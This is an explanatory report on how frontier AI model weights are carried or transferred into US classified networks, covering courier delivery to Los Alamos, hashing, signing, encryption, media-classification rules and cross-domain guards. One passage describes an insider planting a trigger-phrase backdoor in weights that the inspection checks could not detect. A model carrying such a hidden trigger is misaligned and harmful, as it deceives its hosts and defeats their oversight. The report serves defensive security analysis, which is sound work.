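# Controls on moving frontier model weights into and out of classified networks

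## What has to cross into a classified network, and why is it hard to move?

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build. Most people use one by sending text over the internet to the developer's data centre, where the model runs. A military analyst works with secret documents on a classified network, which the government has approved to hold secret information and which has no ordinary connection to the internet. The analyst cannot send those documents out to the developer, so the model has to run inside the classified network. Somebody must therefore carry or transfer a copy of the model, and of every later update, across a boundary built to stop data from crossing it.

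US agencies wrote the controls at that boundary for documents and ordinary software, before these models existed. Most of the public evidence on how well the controls work is American and concerns those earlier uses. Applying it to an AI model takes some reasoning by analogy, since a model differs from a document in size, format and what a thief would gain. The main worry is an insider, someone who misuses authorised access. An insider might work for the developer, a contractor or the host (the government body on whose network the model runs), and could copy or tamper with a model in the channel used to bring it in.

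### The weights

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends almost entirely on a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, the developer's computers process enormous quantities of text and repeatedly make small adjustments to each weight until the model predicts text well. The developer then saves the weights to one or more files. "Frontier weights" are the weights of one of the most capable models.

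To run the model, a computer loads the weights into its processors' memory, turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies those numbers by the weights layer after layer, and turns the result back into text a fragment at a time. None of these steps needs the developer. Developers of open-weight models publish the files, and anyone with suitable hardware can run them without an account. A stolen copy of a closed model would work just as well. The thief would also need software that matches the model's design, but that is much easier to obtain or rebuild, and in a delivery to a classified network it travels with the weights. Once someone has a copy of the files, the developer cannot disable it by canceling their account.

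How big is the file? The arithmetic is short:

file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers rarely disclose the sizes of their frontier models, so the figures here are illustrative. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. At two bytes per parameter, a common and more precise format, the same model takes up 2 terabytes. At half a byte, it takes up 500 gigabytes but loses some accuracy.

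A terabyte is slow to send through a guarded boundary but easy to carry by hand. Sending it over a link that moves one gigabit per second takes about two and a quarter hours, not counting inspection. It would fill 40 single-layer Blu-ray discs or more than 200 DVDs, but it fits on one portable drive. The hardware at the other end doesn't need to be exotic either. A single server with eight Nvidia H200 processors has about 1.1 terabytes of processor memory, just enough to hold the illustrative model, though serving thousands of users would take many such machines.

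The choice of medium affects security. Electronic Design's *Air-Gapped Networks (Part 2)* (2023), by an engineer at a maker of secure storage, describes how staff "finalise" a disc after writing to it, which locks the remaining space so that nobody can add anything later. Discs work well enough for documents, but loading 40 of them for each new model would be impractical. Weights are therefore better suited to drives, which hold far more but are usually rewritable and need tamper protection as well as encryption.

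### Everything else in the delivery

Weights alone do nothing. A working deployment also needs:

- inference software, the program that loads the weights and serves answers to users, along with the drivers and code libraries beneath it;
- configuration, such as the standing instructions that the model receives and the list of who may use which functions;
- in some deployments, classifiers, which are smaller models that screen questions and answers for forbidden uses;
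- security patches for all of this software;
- new versions of the model, each of which usually means a complete new set of weights.

The classifiers have to cross too. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI committed to running its own "safety stack" in the Pentagon's classified environments and to continuing to run and update classifiers there. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) Those updates require an ongoing way to send new files into the network, even when the main model stays the same.

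Moving weights into a classified network is a recurring task, and the leading model can change faster than a replacement is approved. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September 2026 that the leading model changes every month and "maybe every week", according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). A replacement model must pass security reviews before it touches a classified system, Scientific American reported, and Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser, told the magazine that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months". Hosts therefore have a reason to want a faster channel. A faster channel usually has fewer checks or more automated ones, and either choice changes what an insider could do.

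The term "delivery path" covers every step, copy and person between the developer's release of a model or update and its running on the classified network. The copies matter as much as the steps because a terabyte of data that passes through a developer's release server, a courier's drive and a scanning machine may remain in full on each until someone deletes it.

### Networks, levels and gaps

The US government sorts classified information into Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and runs separate networks for different levels. Where two networks meet, staff call the more highly classified one the high side and the other the low side. The terms are relative, so a Secret network is the high side when data arrives from the internet and the low side when data moves on to a Top Secret network.

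- SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, carries information up to Secret for the Defense and State Departments.
- JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, carries Top Secret information and the intelligence material that needs special handling beyond that.
- IL6, or Impact Level 6, is the Defense Department's security level for cloud services that store and process information up to Secret, as Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explained.
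- IL7 is what Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) called a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems.

SIPRNet and JWICS are networks, while the impact levels are standards for computing environments. A model could run in an IL6 environment and answer users who reach it over SIPRNet. IL5, the level below IL6, covers sensitive but unclassified data, and much of the news about "military ChatGPT" concerns IL5.

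An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and less trusted networks, though people use the term loosely. JWICS, for example, is a network with users around the world, not a single isolated computer, and a network that exchanges files with a lower-classification one through an approved gateway is not strictly air-gapped. A person has to carry data across a true air gap, whereas a gateway transfers it by machine, so the main concern becomes how well the machine checks the data.

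### Whose models are on these networks

By September 2026, public reporting placed models from at least two developers, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, in working use on US classified networks. Vincent reported Michael's statement that users of Maven, a Palantir system for intelligence and targeting, had tried both. Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes a contract that reflects OpenAI's classified deployment. Other developers' models may also be in use. In May, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced that SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle had agreed to deploy on IL6 and IL7 environments, but some of the eight were still finalising contracts at the time. Anthropic's Claude, the first model on these networks, was being replaced. Michael put the move to other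 models at about 90 per cent complete, with the rest due by the end of September. An appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts that month, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI portal, does not belong on this list because it offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok only up to IL5, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). But it does show where demand is heading. Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (2026) reported that about half a million of the portal's 1.7 million users use it nearly every day. It also reported that James Mazol, a senior official, said the department would spread frontier models to SIPRNet, JWICS and special access programmes (projects with restrictions beyond the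 ordinary levels). The number of crossings will grow as the department adds networks and vendors.

### Courier, gateway or cloud

The simplest arrangement is an isolated machine that people load by hand. Someone on the low side copies the files to removable media (discs, memory cards, USB drives, tapes or portable hard drives), and an authorised courier takes them to the facility. The files first go into a staging area, an isolated system where incoming data stays until staff have checked it. A data transfer agent, a person authorised to move data to or from a classified system on removable media, then loads them. People carried OpenAI's model by hand to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. This arrangement gives remote attackers no live connection to exploit, but it depends on individuals who, for a time, hold the whole file.

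A network can instead receive data through a cross-domain solution, an approved system that checks selected data against rules before passing it between networks of different classification. Many installations include a data diode, hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. Nobody carries a drive across the boundary, and the system can log each transfer. The difficulty is in checking the data. According to Electronic Design, the scanning software checks whether a file labeled as a PDF really is one, whether it contains potentially classified terms, and whether it contains hidden content, such as white text on a white background or one picture behind another. Software can look for these things in a document because it can read the document, but a terabyte of model weights is made up of learned numbers, with no text to read.

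OpenAI chose the third possibility, a classified region of a commercial cloud. A cloud region is a group of data centres that a provider runs as a unit. A classified region is one that the provider has cut off from its public service and the government has approved for secret work. The weights still have to be moved into the region, and although the provider's staff and systems do much of this work, they too must use a courier, a gateway or both. In its public account of the agreement, OpenAI says who controls the safety software and promises cleared OpenAI engineers on the government's side, but it does not describe how new weights or classifiers cross the boundary.

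OpenAI also ruled out running its models on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field, so that the models could not power autonomous weapons. It did not cite theft as a reason, but a cloud-only rule probably helps against theft too, since it keeps the weights in a few guarded buildings and off equipment that an enemy might capture.

### What the host fears and what the developer fears

The host of a classified network worries that secrets will leave or malicious software will enter, while the developer worries that someone will copy the weights. Nearly every control on the delivery path addresses one or both of these concerns, but a control designed for the host won't necessarily protect the developer.

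The host's existing precautions are serious, and all of them depend on whether the material is classified. In the transfers that Electronic Design describes, the files are scanned for hidden text and viruses, and then an expert in the subject must attest that none of the information is classified. Two people must stay with a classified disc or drive until it is in a safe with two combinations, each known to only one of them.

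When a drive of frontier weights is on its way to a classified facility, it need not contain any government secrets, since the developer trained the model in its own data centres. Read literally, a rule for classified media does not cover the drive until the facility brings it under its own controls. Yet a copy made in transit would harm the developer as much as a copy made inside the facility. Developers can close some of this gap with encryption and contract terms, and governments have their own reasons to keep a rival state from running the same model. But someone has to write those protections in, because the rules for classified material do not include them.

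The same test applies to individual tools. A data diode that points inwards stops both secrets and weights from leaving through that connection, but it doesn't protect copies of the weights that remain on the low side. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that shows any change to it, and a digital signature is cryptographic proof of who vouched for the file. Together they let the host confirm that it has received exactly what the developer released. This helps against tampering in transit but not against theft, since a perfect copy has the same hash as the original. Dual authorisation, a rule that two authorised people must approve an action, can protect the host or the developer, depending on which actions it covers. If it covers loading files onto the high side but not copying them on the low side, only the host benefits from the second approval.

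Developers have little reason to fear that someone will steal weights from a courier if they have already published them. Michael said in May that the Pentagon wanted open-source models alongside proprietary ones, Breaking Defense reported. An attacker may still have reason to alter published weights on their way to the classified network, which would harm the host.

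## How is a model physically delivered to a closed facility?

The best public account of a hand-carried frontier model is Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (April 2026), by Joshua Keating, who toured Los Alamos National Laboratory that January. In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived at the laboratory with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The weights were bound for Venado, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers.

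Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in January that Venado would go onto a classified network, where researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three nuclear weapons laboratories, would share it. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) promised "o1 or another o-series model", with Microsoft's help, and offered safety advice from researchers with security clearances. Neither organisation explained in its announcement how the weights would reach the network.

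### Which came first, the weights or the classified network?

It is unclear when Venado moved to a classified network. Vox reported that scientists first used the system for a wide range of research, and that the laboratory moved it onto a secure network in August, three months after the weights arrived. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced, without giving a month, that Venado was running o3 "after moving to a classified network earlier this year", which would be an odd way to describe a move made in the previous four weeks. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2025), which oversees the weapons laboratories, used the same phrase.

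The laboratory was also writing about the move well before August. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), first published on 8 May, describes the computer's new work "as it moves to a classified network" and quotes Mark Chadwick, an associate director, saying "This move happened quickly". A June newsletter still described the move as upcoming, but it is weak evidence because it reprinted the January announcement. Perhaps the move took several months, with preparation in the spring and the final connection in August, which would make all the sources' wording roughly right.

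The two orders of events imply different kinds of delivery. If Vox's dates are right, staff loaded the weights while Venado was still outside the classified network, and the weights later crossed the boundary inside the machine. They would also have spent about three months on a computer used for general research. If Venado moved before the weights were loaded, they were carried across the boundary separately, in the usual way, and whatever was in the briefcases was then connected to a classified computer.

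Bringing a model in with the machine works only once, so any later model has to cross the boundary to reach Venado unless the laboratory takes the whole computer back out. The original move had already cut off a number of research projects, Vox reported. Demand for newer models is unlikely to be low. Gary Grider, the laboratory's director for high-performance computing, told Vox, "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it."

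Keating did not report whether OpenAI encrypted the weights, who held the key, how many copies travelled or what happened to the drives afterwards. The laboratory and OpenAI did not cover these points in their announcements either. Vox mentions only briefcases containing weights, so it is an assumption that they held drives. There was more than one briefcase, which could mean that a single copy was split between them or that one held a spare copy, but the number may not be significant.

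The controls may have been in place but not made public, since a weapons laboratory has plenty of reasons not to publish its courier arrangements. But the precautions that Vox did describe, armed guards and locks, mainly protect against robbery and offer much less protection against a person who is authorized to open the briefcase.

### Preparing the drive

A sound delivery has to deal with that person too. Most of the steps are ordinary good practice in distributing valuable software, and published rules cover some of the rest. The US National Security Agency's Policy 6-22 (NSA, 2019) contains unusually detailed public rules on storage media. It governs the agency's own systems and does not bind Los Alamos, which belongs to the Department of Energy. It covers labelling, scanning, reuse and disposal but does not mention hashes, signatures or encryption, which other government rules may require.

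For the illustrative one-terabyte model, it is good practice for the developer's release team to gather the weights, inference software, configuration and any classifiers, and list them in a manifest with each file's name, version and size. The manifest lets the host reject a drive containing an unlisted file, though it proves nothing on its own.

A facility may not accept a developer's own drive. In its 2025 training, DISA, the Defense Information Systems Agency, tells defence staff to use removable storage only if their organisation owns it and has approved it, and to keep outside media off its systems. Read literally, that rules out plugging in a drive that belongs to OpenAI. The host can supply a new drive for the developer to fill, or take ownership of the developer's drive on arrival. NSA treats unlabelled media as unclassified while it is still in the vendor's shrink-wrap. Once it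 is unwrapped, staff must protect it at the classification level of the building it is in, so a developer that forgets the label may have trouble taking its drive out of the building. Recording a new drive's serial number also lets both sides identify it.

The release team now hashes every file. The widely used SHA-256 standard produces a 256-bit fingerprint of each one. Computing it requires reading the whole file, which takes about 33 minutes for a terabyte at 500 megabytes a second, so hashing is practical even for large files. A matching hash at the destination shows that the file is the same one the release team hashed, but this check would not detect changes an insider made to the weights before then.

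A bare hash is also weak because anyone who can replace the file on the drive can replace the hash beside it. The developer therefore signs the manifest, including the hashes, with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The host should get the public key through a separate channel, well before the delivery, because anyone who swaps the weights could also swap a key on the same drive. A valid signature proves that somebody with access to the private key approved these exact files, but not that they should have approved them.

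Hashing and signing don't prevent theft, so the developer also encrypts the files, which makes them unreadable without a secret key. A typical strong key is 256 bits, or 32 bytes, so encryption reduces what must be guarded from a terabyte to 32 bytes. Hashing the encrypted files as well as the originals is worthwhile because it lets the host check that the delivery arrived intact before anybody on site has the key.

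The decryption key should travel separately, with a different person and by a different route, and the developer should release it only after the host confirms that the right drive has arrived with its seals unbroken. A courier who copies the drive then can't read the copy. Until the key and the drive are both at the facility, a thief would need two people's cooperation or two thefts to read the files. Separate dispatch does not verify the files themselves. Signing, encryption and separate dispatch are all good practice, but none of them has a basis in Policy 6-22.

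### From the courier to the high side

A chain of custody should record who held the drive, and when, while it is in transit. At each handover, both people sign for the drive's serial number, the number on its tamper-evident seal, and the time. This narrows down the suspects if the drive goes missing or the seal is broken. It won't reveal a careful copy made by someone who held the drive legitimately, so the weights have to be encrypted before the courier receives the drive.

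Published rules cover carrying classified media. NSA allows staff to carry it between the agency's own controlled areas under a separate hand-carrying policy. Defense Department inspectors are instructed to look for written procedures on handling classified material outside its safe or secure room, according to a June 2026 checklist item reproduced by STIG Viewer (2026). But a drive of commercial weights may not be classified yet on its way in, so these rules may not apply to it. Seals and signed receipts are good practice for that delivery, and a developer that wants them should put them in the contract.

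At the facility, the drive goes to the staging area for scanning. A published rule covers this step, at least at NSA, where staff must scan removable media with approved anti-malware software every time they use it in one of the agency's systems. A properly encrypted file looks like random data, so a scanner can't detect malicious code in it, and staff have to decrypt the delivery before the scan means much. Even then, a clean result shows only that the software recognised no known malicious code. Inspecting the weights themselves is a harder problem.

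The host wants to inspect the files before they reach its network, but the developer wants as few readable copies as possible. These aims conflict because inspection puts a complete, readable copy of the model on the staging machine, under the control of people whose job is to move files. A prudent agreement would say who may be in the room while that copy exists and when staff must erase it.

Next the host recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature to confirm that the delivery is what the developer released. This step is also good practice rather than an NSA media rule. Many signature systems use the internet to check whether the signer has cancelled a compromised key. A staging machine is offline, so somebody must bring in an up-to-date list of cancelled keys with the delivery. Contractors have had a similar difficulty with other products. NISPPAC (2026),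 the advisory committee on industrial security, recorded a request from industry for guidance on software licences and firmware updates where "an internet connection cannot be used for validation".

A data transfer agent then loads the files onto the high side. The Pentagon requires individual approval for people who transfer data on SIPRNet, according to the checklist in STIG Viewer's *Classified Reproduction* (2026). After loading, staff should hash the files again on the machine that will run them, because the earlier check covered only the staging copy. A few test questions are also useful, though they show only that the model runs.

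Finally, someone has to list every copy the delivery left behind, including any on a spare drive, and record what happened to each. What happens to the drive depends on which computers it has been plugged into.

### When does the drive itself become classified?

NSA's policy requires staff to protect a drive according to the classification of the data on it or of the most restricted data accessible on the system where they used it, whichever is more restrictive. A drive of unclassified weights therefore becomes a Top Secret drive when somebody plugs it into a Top Secret network, even if nobody copies classified data onto it. Staff must then relabel the drive and may never again use it on a less restricted system.

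An ordinary drive is writable, so once it has been connected to a classified machine, nobody can be sure that nothing was copied onto it. Software can't easily check this. *Trusted Download*, an old Defense Security Service (DSS) procedure for contractors, explains that an information system "cannot recognize or distinguish information based on content", so staff must treat everything on it alike. If media hold classified information, New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB) similarly forbids agencies to use them with a system of lower classification.

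By the same logic, NSA lets an optical disc keep its lower classification if the user can confirm that the disc drive on the more classified system is read-only, because then nothing could have been written to the disc. A developer could get its media back this way, but it would be awkward because a frontier model fills so many discs. The exception does not cover ordinary portable drives, even when a device blocks writing to them. Extending it to a drive would take a formal request to a senior NSA official, who decides case by case. NSA also lets staff write less restricted data from a classified system onto brand-new media, which can then carry the lower label, if a supervisor and a security officer authorise it, but that rule does not apply to the drive that brought the model in.

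NSA also allows staff to use each magnetic or solid-state drive for only one transfer between systems of different classification. These drives are the only practical media for frontier weights, so every new model needs a new drive. A host under this policy that received one model a month would collect 12 used drives a year, each holding a complete model unless someone had wiped or destroyed it.

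In practice, the developer can't get its drive back in a usable state. Before a classified drive can leave for a place that NSA doesn't control, staff must sanitise it, which means removing the data so thoroughly that no known technique could recover it. For media that has held classified information, the policy calls for "destruction procedures", and its examples of sanitising methods include shredding, grinding and incineration. An official then records the drive's make and serial number, the method, who carried it out, who will receive the remains, and the names of at least two people who verified the result. The verifiers may include the people who destroyed the drive.

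The developer can afford to lose the drive, but it needs to know what happened to the copy of the weights on it. NSA requires a drive to be sanitised before it is released but sets no deadline for sanitising one that stays. A host could keep the drive in a safe for years, with the weights still on it, without breaking any rule in Policy 6-22. If the developer wants the drive destroyed within, say, a week of loading, and wants a copy of the record, it has to negotiate for both.

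A two-drive handover would avoid some of this. The developer's drive connects only to an unclassified staging machine, and the host uses its own drive to move the files from there to the classified network. Under NSA's logic, the developer's drive never becomes classified, so its courier can wait for the files to load and take the drive home the same day, while the host's drive becomes classified and stays. However, this method creates one more full copy of the model, on hardware the developer doesn't control. DISA's advice against outside media could also be an obstacle, even for an unclassified machine.

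For classified systems run by contractors, the current rules are harder for an outsider to check. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees about 6,000 of these systems. It used to publish its manual, the *Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency Assessment and Authorization Process Manual* (2020), which included appendices on data transfer procedures and media sanitisation, and a log for security seals. A newer guide has replaced it. According to DCSA's *NISP Cybersecurity Office (NCSO)* page, contractors can download the guide from a government system and others can request a copy by email. At NISPPAC's March 2026 meeting, an industry representative complained that individual officials gave conflicting direction about how to destroy IT material from special access programmes. Even with the guide, a developer whose weights sit on a drive in such a programme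 could get different answers from different officials about how to destroy the drive.

By the same logic, what could have happened to OpenAI's drives depends on the order of events at Los Alamos, though this is an analogy because the Department of Energy has its own media rules. If Vox's dates are right, the drives were connected to Venado only while it was outside the classified network, and the OpenAI representative could have carried them home. If Venado had already moved to the classified network, the drives probably had to stay or be destroyed. The order makes no difference for Venado's internal storage. NSA's policy covers storage inside a computer as well as portable drives, and under a similar rule the disks holding o3 became permanently classified when the machine joined the network.

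## What can a cross-domain solution check in a file of model weights?

Under NSA's media rules, a host that receives a new model every month uses up a drive every month. A cross-domain solution avoids this by sending the files over a cable and inspecting them automatically on the way. It can check things such as a weights file's format, its size and whether it matches what the developer signed, but not how the model will behave, which is what the host would most like to know.

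### How a guard handles a file

Engineers call the inspecting component a guard. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) describes a guard as a network proxy that also filters data. The guard takes in a file from one network and sends its own copy to the other, so no connection directly links the two networks.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory develops ISSE, one of the better documented guards. *Cross-domain Transfer* (Gwin and Barrett, 2016), an article published by the Defense Department information centre CSIAC, reports that there were 73 ISSE systems worldwide in September 2015 and that ISSE could transfer more than 140 file types.

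The general requirements are in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US standards institute's catalogue of protective measures, also numbered SP 800-53. Its control AC-4, on information flow, has 30 enhancements, and most of them address cross-domain solutions. A transfer that follows them goes roughly like this, though the order varies between products:

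1. A server on the low side receives the file and identifies the sender, so that investigators can later trace the transfer to a person or organisation.
2. The guard breaks the file down into parts that need different rules, such as the text, attachments and metadata of a document. It also opens archives, because a file packed inside another file is harder to inspect.
3. It checks each part's type and structure against the specification for that format. The file name alone is not enough.
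4. Filters scan for malicious code, forbidden words and hidden content. When an ISSE filter flags a file, the guard pulls it from the queue and puts it in a human reviewer's inbox.
5. The guard reads the permitted content into a standard internal form and writes a new file from it. Anything that doesn't fit the format gets left behind. NIST considers this one of the most effective defences against malicious files.
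6. If every filter has finished without an error, the guard releases the new file to a server on the high side.
7. It logs what each filter did and found.

NIST lets each organisation decide many of the details of AC-4, including which filters to use and what counts as forbidden. Two guards can therefore both satisfy AC-4 while checking quite different things, so a developer who knows only that a host's guard "implements AC-4" knows little about what will happen to a file of weights.

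### Why a diode isn't enough

A data diode does none of this inspection. AWS's *What is a Cross-Domain Solution?* describes a common design that uses a single strand of fibre-optic cable. The cable has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so data can't travel back. This is a stronger guarantee than a guard's rules can give, because it doesn't depend on anyone writing the rules correctly. But it covers only the direction of travel, so a diode that points into a classified network will carry a malicious file as well as a good one.

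For that reason, the Australian Cyber Security Centre advises against relying on a diode alone. In its standard one-way design, filtering machines sit on both sides of the diode. A two-way system has a separate path in each direction, commonly with its own diode and filters, so that a weakness in the inbound filters doesn't automatically expose the outbound path.

One-way hardware also makes large files harder to transfer. The receiving machine can't report a missing packet or request it again. A terabyte takes nearly 700 million network packets of ordinary size, and if even one is lost, the hash won't match. Senders can add redundant data to let the receiver repair small losses. If that fails, someone has to use another channel, such as a telephone call, to request a new transfer.

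### How a guard gets approved

The NSA's National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office writes the security requirements for guards and oversees their testing. A guard must be on the office's baseline list before an American agency can deploy it, according to *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a Pentagon briefing by Adam (2024). Listing involves a laboratory security assessment, and a second assessment checks the guard as installed at the site. The guard then needs regular patches, compliance visits and annual reaccreditation. Networks for Top Secret intelligence and special access programmes may follow a different process.

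The office calls its requirements "Raise the Bar" and updates them annually. According to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, they apply to all cross-domain solutions that protect US classified information and to those that American companies sell for export. The office keeps its detailed standards, including those on filtering, on Intelink, the government's information-sharing service, so outsiders can't look up whether the standards cover model weights.

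According to Adam, an agency that wants to pass a new kind of file has three options. It can buy a product already on the list, perhaps with new rules. It can pay to modify one for an unusual data format, which means more testing in a certified laboratory. Or it can build a new guard, which takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars. Weights would probably need one of the first two options, because guards already take in files, check them and pass them on, even though the format is new to most of them.

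The Australian Cyber Security Centre calls for a new risk assessment whenever an organisation extends a cross-domain solution beyond its original purpose, so an agency's approval of a guard for documents doesn't cover weights. Once the host has approved a rule for a weight format, later models in that format should be able to use it, though each model would still need its own review. A developer that keeps changing its file format would lose some of this benefit, because each change could require new laboratory tests of the guard.

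### Files that can run code

The choice of file format matters more than almost anything the guard does afterwards. Many developers have saved models with pickle, the Python programming language's built-in method for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer. Loading a pickle file prepared by an attacker can therefore run the attacker's code.

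Gilkarov and Dubin (2025) call this a serialisation attack. They propose to disarm and reconstruct the model file, much as a guard does with a document, so that the numbers get through without the malicious code. This makes sense when the file arrives only as a pickle. But a filter can make mistakes in telling harmful instructions from legitimate ones, and a developer delivering its own model doesn't need to send instructions at all.

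Safetensors, a newer format, holds only data, so a program that loads a file copies numbers into memory and has no code to execute. The first eight bytes give the length of a header, which lists every array of numbers in the file with its name, number format, dimensions and position. The header may also include free-text notes. The rest of the file is the numbers.

The simplest policy for a host is to accept weights only in a data-only format, such as safetensors, and reject pickle files. The host can then check the file type, which is easier than searching for malicious code. The policy can't cover the inference software, which is code and arrives by the same path, so the host still has to inspect that software by the usual methods. A bug in the part that reads safetensors files could make even a data-only file dangerous.

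### What the numbers give away

With a safetensors file, a guard can do some useful arithmetic. Suppose the header declares an array with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns at two bytes per number:

8,192 × 8,192 × 2 = 134,217,728 bytes

The guard can confirm that the header assigns exactly that many bytes to the array, and that all the arrays together fill the file with no gaps or overlaps. It can also compare the names and dimensions with the developer's manifest. These checks would catch a truncated file, a second file added to the end, or the wrong model. NIST also provides for filters that test whether values fall within an expected range, which could detect a block of weights that had turned into zeros or implausibly large numbers.

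These checks don't show what the model will do. Unlike a forbidden word in a document, a weight of 0.0137 means nothing until the computer combines it with billions of others. If an insider trained a model to give bad answers whenever a certain phrase appeared, the altered file could have the same arrays, size and range of numbers as the original, and the guard would have no rule for detecting the change.

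Model weights roughly fit NIST's category of "unstructured data", which covers data, such as images and audio, whose structure doesn't help anyone write rules about what the data conveys. The safetensors format labels every array, but the labels don't help with writing such rules. NIST allows human review when automated filters can't decide, but a person can't judge weights any better than a filter can. At one number per second, a reviewer would need about 32,000 years to read a trillion weights.

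The host can learn more by running the model in the staging area and asking it questions. A guard doesn't perform this test. The test covers only the questions that somebody thought to ask, so it would probably miss a hidden behaviour that depends on an unusual phrase.

AI security specialists don't claim to have a reliable detector for related attacks either. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft set of requirements for protecting AI systems against the most capable governments, calls the robust detection of adversarial content in incoming data an open research problem. It would hold all incoming data in isolation until the data has been through automated screening and human review. That passage concerns material such as poisoned training data and inputs that trick a model into misbehaving. Applying it to finished weights is an analogy, but there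 is little reason to think that weights are easier to screen.

### When the guard's methods get in the way

Rebuilding a file works well for documents but offers little protection with model weights. If a guard reads a safetensors file and writes a new one, it can drop the free-text notes in the header and anything else the rules don't permit. But it must copy the numbers exactly, and any hidden behaviour is in those numbers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also describes "lossy" conversion, which preserves the useful information in a file while changing the underlying data. Rounding the weights would be a rough equivalent, but it would give the host a slightly different model from the one the developer tested, with no assurance that the hidden behaviour had gone.

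Even a harmless rebuild can break the developer's signature, because changing one byte of the header changes the file's hash. The host could verify the signature before the rebuild and trust the guard from then on. Or the developer could sign a separate hash for each array, so that a new header wouldn't invalidate the signature. For a strict data-only format, it is probably better to check the structure, leave the file unchanged and verify the original signature again on the high side. The host loses very little by skipping the rebuild, and it keeps a check that doesn't depend on the guard.

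Encryption causes a more serious conflict. One AC-4 enhancement requires organisations to stop encrypted data from bypassing the checks. They can decrypt it, block it, cut the connection or define another procedure. If the guard decrypts the weights, the developer has the same problem as with a staging machine, and the guard also needs access to the key. The host could instead define a procedure that lets the encrypted file through if its signature is valid, then inspect the contents in a staging area on the high side. The developer would have fewer readable copies to worry about, but the host would have admitted a file to its side of the boundary before it could read the contents.

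The number of copies can grow quickly. Arbit, a Danish company, advertises a diode with no maximum file size except the disk space on its proxy servers, which implies that those servers store the file as it passes. For files that are hard to inspect, OPSWAT, another security company, describes a system that makes two copies. One is analyzed in an isolated environment while the other waits in a landing zone, and only a verdict of clean or dirty crosses between domains. This protects the host well, but it puts another complete copy of the developer's model on someone else's disk, and a guard that logs every transfer won't necessarily log when each temporary copy was erased.

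### What a valid signature establishes

Nobody at the boundary can judge the weights' values, so the host relies mostly on the developer's signature for confidence in them. A machine can routinely check that signature, and CSIAC lists digital signatures among the things ISSE's filters check. A guard can therefore repeat the check that staff make on a couriered drive, and reject weights that a network administrator altered after the developer signed them.

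The signature can't show whether the weights were altered before they were signed. If someone at the developer changes the weights before the release team hashes them, the team will unknowingly sign the altered model, and the signature will pass every later check, including the guard's. It will also pass if the signer makes the change, or if a thief obtains the private key and signs a different file.

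Even after the developer has cancelled a stolen key and the host has received the updated list, the host still has to question every model signed with that key, including the legitimate ones. To identify those, the developer needs a separate record of every file it meant to release, stored where the thief could not have changed it.

The signature on an older model remains valid even after the developer has fixed a flaw in that model. The host should therefore compare the version in the signed manifest with the version it expected, and a guard could be configured to reject anything older.

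### How long a terabyte takes

The transfer itself needn't take long. A terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, takes 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second (Gb/s) and about 13 minutes at 10 Gb/s. Real systems are slower than their cables because they also have to process the data. The speeds below are for products on sale, and none was measured with model weights. They come from Everfox (2025), Boeing's *HardwareWall cross-domain data protection*, OPSWAT's *Cross-Domain Transfer (Data Diode)* and NATO's catalogue entry *Everfox Data Guard 780*.

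| System | Published speed | Time for 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Everfox High Speed Guard | more than 9 Gb/s | under 15 minutes |
| Boeing HardwareWall | up to 6 Gb/s | 22 minutes |
| Boeing HardwareWall, tactical version | up to 0.8 Gb/s | 2.8 hours |
| OPSWAT diode, gigabit licence | 0.5 Gb/s for files | 4.4 hours |
| OPSWAT diode, basic licence | 0.1 Gb/s | 22 hours |
| Everfox Data Guard, as listed by NATO | "200Gb/hr" for files | 5 or 40 hours |

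The last row has two answers because "Gb" normally means gigabits, which gives 40 hours, but people often write it when they mean gigabytes, which gives five hours. The same catalogue entry lists up to 8.5 Gb/s for a continuous stream of data. On either reading, moving files securely is at least 19 times slower on that product, so it would be unwise to apply any vendor's headline speed to weights.

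Some guards also limit file size. In 2016 ISSE accepted only files smaller than 2 gigabytes. For larger files, its developers supplied a Large File Slicer, which cuts the file into pieces, sends them through the guard in parallel with security checks, and reassembles them on the other side. A one-terabyte file, the size of the illustrative model, would need more than 500 pieces. A slice from the middle of a safetensors file has no header, so the guard can't check the file's structure from that slice alone. A machine has to check the structure before the file is cut or after it is reassembled. Model developers can make this easier by saving the model as many smaller files, each with its own header, and large models often come that way already.

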